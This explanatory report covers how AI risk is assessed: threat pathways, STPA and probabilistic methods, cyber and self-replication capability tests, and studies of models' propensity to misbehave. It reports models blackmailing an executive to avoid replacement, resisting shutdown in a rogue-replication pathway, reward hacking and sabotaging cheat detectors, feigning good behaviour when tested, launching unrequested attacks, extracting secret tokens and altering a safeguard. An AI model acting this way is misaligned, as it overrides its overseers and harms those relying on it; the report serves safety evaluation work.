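Attack chains assume a human attacker, but a pathway can do without one. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, described a pathway it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves outside anyone's control. It grew out of a term METR introduced in 2023, "autonomous replication and adaptation". In general terms, the stages are:

1. A capable model gets beyond its developer's control, for example because somebody steals it.
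2. Copies of it start to operate with no human in charge.
3. The copies obtain money and computing power.
4. They use these to run more copies.
5. They avoid or resist attempts to shut them down.
6. The resulting population of agents does serious harm.

This pathway is much easier to work with than the general claim that resources help with almost any goal. A cloud company can ask whether an AI agent could rent its computers without proving who is paying. Making that difficult would hinder stage 3, even if the company knows nothing about the agents' aims.

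The stages interact, though, and estimating each one once, in order, would miss this. Stages 3 and 4 reinforce each other, because more copies can earn more money, which pays for more copies. Avoiding shutdown is listed fifth, but the agents have to manage it from the beginning, and it probably becomes easier as they spread.

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

Harm can also happen when every part of a system works as its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. Analysts look for commands that people or machines might give wrongly, and for information that fails to reach whoever gives the commands. The aviation, rail and car industries already use STPA. Its supporters often cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

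Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imagined AI company. The company uses an AI agent for research, the agent has access to secret code, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The analysis had four stages:

1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses, such as stolen intellectual property and damage to the company's reputation, and started from 18 hazards.
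2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they give, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to let it last for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might happen.

The security team might fail to order the agent's shutdown during a leak, or might order it when there is no leak. It might also give the order too late, or keep the agent switched off long after fixing the problem. Mylius looked more closely at the late shutdown. In this scenario, the team notices an attempted leak, but the company wants urgent research finished. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers, so the agent keeps running and the code gets out. No software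 has malfunctioned, so an analyst looking only for broken parts would probably miss this scenario.

A second scenario involves missing feedback. A program sends a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of it behind, and the program has no way to detect this. A fault tree could include the bug, since it is an ordinary fault. STPA also leads the analyst to ask how the program would detect whether the wipe had worked, which suggests adding a check.

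The output is a list of unsafe commands and their causes, each linked to a particular loss, so a company that changes its system can see which parts of the analysis to redo. Mylius also points to a trial at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the trial dealt with keeping ordinary online services running, which is a different problem from an agent that may be working against the company.

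The AI demonstration gives good reason to prefer STPA to an unstructured discussion among experts, which is roughly what AI companies' safety frameworks describe, but no reason to prefer it to a carefully made fault tree, since nobody built one for comparison. Mylius compared the results with a published outline of a safety argument for the same imagined set-up and found causes that the outline had not made explicit. But the outline was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

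Mylius considers the likely objections that STPA is slow, expensive, unfamiliar to AI companies and subjective. He replies that a company can begin with a single loss, that staff who already know system safety can learn the method in a few weeks, and that expert judgement may be the best guide when nothing similar has happened before. Relying on judgement makes it hard to set priorities, because STPA produces a list without probabilities. Mylius suggests ranking unsafe commands by the hazards attached to them, but if 50 commands could lead to the worst hazard, the company still has to decide which to deal with first.

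### Probabilistic risk assessment

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how likely a chain of events is and how much damage it would do. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to study how a sequence of failures could damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to general-purpose AI, which has no comparable record of past failures and can affect far more than the site where it operates.

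An assessor using their version starts with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances, and the areas of society it could affect. The assessor then combines forward and backward searches. If company C's agent published a flawed software package, the flaw could be deliberate or the result of poor work. The framework covers both cases, because a system can cause harm through either skill or incompetence.

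Assessors also consider how a harm might grow after it first occurs. Small harms can accumulate, several systems can fail together, and attackers can exploit a weakness that arose by accident. Assessors then produce a report card that places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and they record the assumptions behind each placement.

The framework can turn up pathways that a team focused on well-known risks would overlook. But as Murray and colleagues point out, it can also produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Just ten entries under each of the four headings give 10,000 combinations. Two competent assessors could pursue different ones and produce quite different report cards for the same model.

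### Choosing which scenarios to model

SaferAI's researchers faced the same problem with cyber attacks. They combined five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with 16 kinds of target and seven types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They then removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

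The types of attack also needed work. The original list, from a Google DeepMind study, included items such as phishing, which is only one step in most attacks. The researchers consulted cybersecurity experts and replaced these with fuller descriptions of how an attack unfolds. They ended up with nine scenarios:

- phishing by amateurs
- data theft using bought passwords
- breaking into networks through phishing and password-stealing software
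- flooding a service with traffic until it stops working
- ransomware against a small company
- ransomware against a large company
- sabotage of a small infrastructure site
- sabotage of a large infrastructure site
- espionage by a highly capable state

The small and large versions are there to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

Because the team chose attacks where it expected AI to help, the share of the nine models in which AI raises the risk is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general. The team also preferred familiar attacks, although experts told it that AI might make new combinations possible, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. The team thought such attacks were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That judgement may have been sensible, but the nine models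 can't test it because it influenced which attacks were chosen.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) uses an outcome-first method. It starts with catastrophic outcomes, identifies threat scenarios that could produce them, and then identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario. Testers therefore know which harm each capability would contribute to. But like any method that works backward from outcomes, it misses harms that nobody listed at the start.

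### What the chosen scenarios miss

There is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. The SaferAI models cover nine of 560 combinations, but that doesn't mean they cover 1.6% of the risk, because many of the discarded combinations were nearly impossible and others closely resembled the ones kept. Nobody knows the right percentage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some breadth for depth, because only detailed scenarios were credible enough for experts to estimate. They wanted a figure for total risk, but their method doesn't produce one.

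Routes can also be missing from within a scenario. Statisticians often allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that an event happens in some way the diagram doesn't show. Murray and colleagues recognised that the term was important but set it to zero to keep their models simple. In company C's fault tree, that would mean assuming there is no fifth explanation for the copied records. As Jackson and colleagues observed about partial sets of scenarios, a total calculated like this is more like a lower bound. But if experts exaggerate the probabilities of the routes they do consider, the total could still be too high.

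Comparing independent searches would give a rough idea of how many pathways are missing. Software inspectors sometimes estimate undiscovered defects this way. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), five more than the 25 the teams found between them. The real number is probably higher, since two teams that have read the same papers will tend to think of the same pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for risks that nobody has imagined, though it's hard to say how large it should be.

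The problem is more serious when someone wants an overall figure. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists the first comprehensive assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry as one of the organisation's aims. That assessment could include rogue replication, but even a perfect account of rogue replication would leave out an agent that does all its damage from inside the company that built it.

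More scenarios won't help if the harm isn't a simple chain of events. Suppose company C's agent makes very few mistakes for six months. Its reviewers relax, so they are more likely to miss a hidden flaw. If they miss it, the agent's record still looks excellent, and they relax further. A standard fault tree has no loops, so an analyst would have to pick one moment and estimate how careful the reviewers are then. Touzet and colleagues give a similar example with an AI model that detects phishing. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so an analyst who treats attempt 101 as a fresh start will underestimate the chance that an attack eventually succeeds.

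Slow harms are harder still, because they may lack the discrete events these methods start from. Critch's story about companies that automate until people depend on them has no first event for an event tree and no single failure to put at the top of a fault tree. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. STPA does better with the reviewers at company C, because an analyst can draw the feedback they receive and notice that it contains no information about flaws they missed. STPA could in principle cover a wider system, and Mylius suggests including regulators and suppliers of computing power among the controllers. But the analyst still has to include somebody who could give the command that prevents the loss, and it's unclear who that would be in Critch's story.

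## Evidence about what a model can do

Testers can directly check the steps on a pathway that depend on the model's abilities, as they did when they told the invented model M to hide flaws from reviewers. Testing the model can't show whether the other steps would succeed, because those depend on passwords, alerts or what an attacker wants.

### From exam questions to trials with people

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. By 2025 the best systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Such results are relevant to the steps of an attack where the attacker lacks knowledge. But whoever wrote the test has already chosen useful questions and worded them clearly, whereas a real attacker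 has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and put the answers to use.

An isolated task requires the model to act. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests a single step of an attack, such as getting into a badly written website. The model starts with the information that a weakness exists and is within reach, which real intruders often lack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such challenges are too simple and poorly represent defenders who monitor their systems.

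Simulated environments test whether a model can carry out the steps in sequence. A cyber range, for example, is an artificial network of computers in which the model has to find its own way from a starting point to a goal. It can show whether the model recovers from a mistake at step 9 that has no effect until step 20. The designers still choose the goal, the starting point and how the defenders behave.

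In a trial with people, researchers give some participants a model and compare them with similar people who don't have one. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one measures uplift directly. But each trial uses a fixed model version, time limit and set of equipment, and the volunteers may be less determined than someone who wants to cause harm.

Trials with people are the most realistic test for misuse, but if the threat is an agent acting alone, a good simulation is closer to the real situation than a study of how novices use a chatbot. More realistic tests also take longer, so the most realistic evidence tends to cover the fewest attempts and the oldest models.

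### DeepMind's search for the expensive steps

A test of a step that was already easy for attackers reveals little about risk. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to find the steps where help would matter most. The team, from Google DeepMind, started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past attacks. It settled on seven types:

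- phishing
- malicious software, including ransomware
- flooding a service with traffic
- intercepting messages between two parties
- slipping commands into a website's database
- planting malicious scripts in web pages
- exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about

The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most. It studied records of real break-ins and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of work and the money that a Google security specialist of average skill would need without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

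Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. These averages are sensitive to outliers. The last stage, in which intruders carry out their objective, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded.

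This gives a rough way to turn a test result into an estimate of an attack's cost. If AI halved the cost of a stage that makes up 36% of the total, the whole attack would cost 18% less. However, the estimates are for a Google specialist, while the usual misuse argument is about people who lack such skills. A beginner may be unable to prepare the tools no matter how much they spend, so AI help could matter far more than these percentages suggest.

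Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 unpublished challenges from a company called Pattern Labs, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations of an idea that didn't work.

The model's success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting weaknesses. This breakdown is more useful than the total of 11 because it shows that the model did best at staying hidden, which Rodriguez and colleagues say most testing neglects, and did badly at gathering information, one of the two most common bottlenecks. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that current AI mainly helped them work faster and at a larger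 scale.

Later models did much better on harder tests. CyScenarioBench, from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), requires a model to complete a whole attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a collection of scores by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 29% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared directly with 11 out of 50 because the tasks are different, but the 2025 conclusion clearly doesn't apply to the newer models.

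### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

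A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. By itself, the increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

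The Last Ones tests the middle and end of an attack chain, starting after the intruder has gained access to the network. The range has no defenders, few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

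AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has much stronger protections, including automated security software on its computers, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

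| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
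| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A criminal could afford many attempts at that price. However, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from doing such work, and a criminal would have to get around them.

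Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company make it easier to attack, and others make it harder. It had no security staff to respond to alerts, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A network setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. But the range also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, which give real intruders many of their opportunities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC also warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

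For a threat model, the most important omission is probably the team of defenders. A 15-hour run gives them a lot of time to notice something, if anyone is watching.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work is a bottleneck in biology that software tests can't reproduce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether a chatbot would help beginners complete it. In this randomised trial, 153 novices either used AI models from mid-2025 or relied on the internet without them. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus.

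In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the other group, which was nearly the same size. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would usually have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate.

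A later analysis pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from roughly 0.7 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to trust it less than the main comparison.

The UK government's 2025 summary of AISI's work sounds more alarming, since it lists AI helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't have done. Both findings could be true, because a model may help a beginner complete one procedure but not a long sequence of them, where one spoiled sample can undo several days of work.

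Neither result settles what to do about a new model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Hong's trial can't rule out such help either, given the upper end of its interval. It also can't show how much help a late-2026 model would give, or how much better people have become at using chatbots since the summer of 2025. The participants worked in an already equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether an attacker could get the materials.

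### The skills needed for self-replication

Testing METR's whole rogue replication pathway would mean letting a model spread, so AISI built the RepliBench benchmark (April 2025) to test the component skills separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a server, running a copy on another computer, and keeping it running.

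The best model AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest version of each task, that fell to 9 groups. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of lightly protected servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

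These results make the pathway more useful to a defender, because they show that identity checks were one of the steps where models failed in 2025. But success on separate steps doesn't show that a model can complete the whole pathway. An agent that can do each of four steps half the time might do all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), much more often if it can retry, or never if the steps interfere. Failing one step doesn't necessarily prevent an attack either, since a human accomplice could pass the identity check.

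AISI's broader report on trends, published at the end of 2025, again found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, these signs appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously. That last finding is about propensity, which a benchmark that instructs a model to replicate can't measure.

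### From a score to real attacks

A high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test. To cause real harm, someone must also have access to the model, get past its safeguards, choose a target and avoid getting caught. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. That is a fair reason to distrust predictions of disaster based on benchmarks alone, but not to ignore the scores, because safeguards may have worked, and attacks take time to organise and discover.

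Real-world data are hard to interpret too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. Epoch AI points out that some of this increase may come from more searching rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free use. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found nearly all the other flaws.

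### When failing a test means little

Elicitation is what testers do to get a model's best performance, such as giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. If they do this badly, their results reflect the set-up as much as the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was allowed only 30 commands per challenge, and its 11 successes don't show how many it would have achieved with 300 commands.

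When AISI tracks progress over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task to keep results comparable, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. On The Last Ones, where the limit was 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

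A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part the test is meant to measure. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly tackled the industrial equipment, so the failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack power stations or factories. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI gave a similar warning in its July comparison of freely downloadable and closed models. AISI warned that a failed run doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or just couldn't keep a long plan going. The two causes need different forecasts, because better software around the model might quickly fix the second.

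There is also the possibility that a model recognises the test and holds back, which belongs with the evidence on propensity.

A model's failure is more informative when testers have tried hard to prevent it. If several teams give a model good tools and large budgets and it still fails in the same place, that is decent evidence of a real limit, unlike a single failure with a basic set-up.

### Old models and saturated tests

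Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend by a wide margin. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two did, although AISI's testers were better placed than almost anyone to make that prediction.

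Versions of a model with the same name can differ widely in ability. Epoch AI traced part of the argument over Mythos Preview to people comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities, rather than with the much stronger version that partner organisations received in April. Anyone who based a safety decision on the early version's scores would have underestimated the model those partners could use.

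Saturation was a second cause of the argument. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Several of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked equal were nearly saturated. Epoch AI then combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% intervals were wide (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months), but the estimates showed a gap that the older tests were too saturated to detect.

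A test can saturate at scores well below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible. Saturation also makes rankings unreliable for predicting how models will do on harder problems. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, which it nearly completed. A few months later, it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A saturated test still establishes a minimum level of ability, but it can't show how far above that minimum a model is, or whether two models are equally dangerous.

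### Why test at all

Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is. That makes test results useful as a lower bound, provided nobody treats them as an upper one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this into a simple mathematical model. They imagine a scale of danger on which an AI system's true level is *y*ₜ, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If *r*(*u*) is how sensitive the tests are at level *u*, the probability that testers miss a system that has crossed a threshold *y*\* is:

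P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

Suppose the sensitivity *r* is 1 everywhere. Testers then miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time, but miss one three units past it only 5% of the time. So even mediocre tests will probably detect that a system has passed the threshold eventually, and better tests will detect it sooner. If nobody has built tests above the threshold, *r* is zero there and testers never detect it.

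The formula assumes that danger can be measured on one scale and that testers can rank their tests by difficulty. Test results don't always fit these assumptions. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the labels evidently didn't match how difficult the challenges were for that model. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it, and Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in exploitation. An analyst would do better to apply the formula to one step of a pathway at a time than to "cyber danger" as a whole.

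Testing has already given some useful warning. AISI reported in April 2026 that a model could take over a weakly defended network, and in December that two models could take over a hardened one. An organisation that acted on the first report had almost eight months before the second to install updates, restrict access and assign someone to monitor its alerts.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near current models' level and tests well above it. The easier tests track progress, and the harder ones limit how long a dangerous jump can go unnoticed. The harder tests may produce only zeros for a while, so they are hard to justify to funders. But Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of testing, so a team that waits for its current test to saturate before starting the next will probably be late.

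## Evidence about what a model tends to do

In the invented example of company C, model M hid flaws in 30 of 100 attempts when testers told it to, but in only 1 of 2,000 ordinary tasks. The second rate is an estimate of the model's propensity to hide flaws, and it is much harder to estimate accurately than the first.

### Why a tendency is hard to measure

If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, testers know that it can. A single test can't show what a model tends to do, because its behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools, how hard the task is and what has already gone wrong. A model that never cheats on easy problems may cheat often on impossible ones. The result therefore depends partly on which situations testers choose to try.

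The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, but one that would misbehave in real use can behave well during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often than before.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where propensity fits into an estimate of risk. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, and split the risk into three factors:

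P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm, if it does)

Propensity, or what a model tends to do, is the middle factor. In 2024, some researchers thought the science of propensity was too immature to be the main support for a safety claim. They preferred to argue that a model couldn't scheme, couldn't do serious harm, or couldn't get past the controls around it. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they can't do something, so safety claims depend more on controls and on evidence about propensity.

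Evidence about propensity can support three different claims:

- **The behaviour is possible.** One well-documented case is enough.
- **It occurs at some rate in a test.** Researchers need many runs and a clear rule for what counts.
- **It occurs at some rate in use.** Researchers need records of real use, or tests that closely resemble it.

People often quote a rate from a test as if it were a rate in use.

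### Staged workplaces

The best-known staged scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

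The study shows that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to. The 96% rate comes from a test designed to produce the behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It also said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is therefore almost no help in estimating how often an office's email assistant will blackmail someone.

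Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI used a wider range of scenarios in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Bronson Schoen and colleagues measured "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information a user needs. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider rules against deception before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

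These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as misbehaviour. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether AI agents help to cover up crimes, points out that two of Schoen and colleagues' scenarios tested whether a model would secretly report illegal activity to the Chinese or American authorities. It isn't obvious that a well-behaved model should keep quiet, and the study says that Schoen and colleagues didn't specify the right behaviour. Testers who measure hacking skill can check whether the model got into the system, but measuring propensity also requires judging what the model should have done.

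### Bad habits from training

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to misbehave. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the training examples showed users requesting the same insecure code for a class, the models didn't give such answers. This suggests that the apparent deceit, rather than the flaws in the code, caused the malicious answers.

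When researchers deliberately put a bad habit into a model, they can check whether a safety test finds it, because they know what the habit is. But they can't learn from such a model how often ordinary training would produce the same habit.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. Reward hacking is cheating to earn a high score during training, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing such cheats. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked, but didn't train it to do anything worse than cheat.

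Once the model had learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in longer tasks with tools, so a tester who only chatted with the model could have missed the problem. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, apparently because it no longer learned to link cheating with being a bad actor.

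The general arguments often don't explain how a system would acquire unintended aims. This experiment provides an example, in which a common flaw in training led to sabotage that nobody had intended. However, the researchers supplied the documents and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often a normal training run would go wrong.

### Attacks that nobody requested

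By 2026, testers could base scenarios on what models had done outside the laboratory. AISI based one simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses from the internet, so nothing could reach a real target. AISI ran the test with the model's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, switched off.

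Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results that AISI published in late September. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the challenge in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's propensity to attack and its capability. A weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer attacks, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may overstate how much more willing the newer model was.

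A clearer instruction also cut the rate of this behaviour by a factor of about 30, but didn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published more than three weeks before AISI's post, gives a lower count than the post does, 60 out of 499 runs (12%), perhaps because AISI later changed the test or its way of counting. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 out of 500 (0.4%).

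GPT-6 Astra tried to get permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, while the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. OpenAI reports that 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after identifying them as automated in its reasoning. An organisation that relies on its agent to ask for permission needs a person available to answer.

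OpenAI had got a very different result from a test with a similar purpose. It gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer in a part of the surrounding system they were not authorized to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that part in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cited a result of 0% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as evidence that the model was its most aligned.

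The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI had warned in the system card that its test covered only two planted services and gave limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result illustrates why that warning mattered.

### Replaying real work

A company can look for misbehaviour in records of how people use its models. But comparing an old model with a new one this way is difficult, because people may give the new one harder tasks. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation the same up to the last step, then had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce that step. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and another AI system checked the results for misbehaviour.

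The checker raised a serious flag on 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. A serious flag marks behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that was blocking the release of unreviewed code.

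| What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the forbidden part of OpenAI's hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completing an attack on outside software in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Working around a warning or refusal in a simulated office | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data in a research task set by Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious flags on replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

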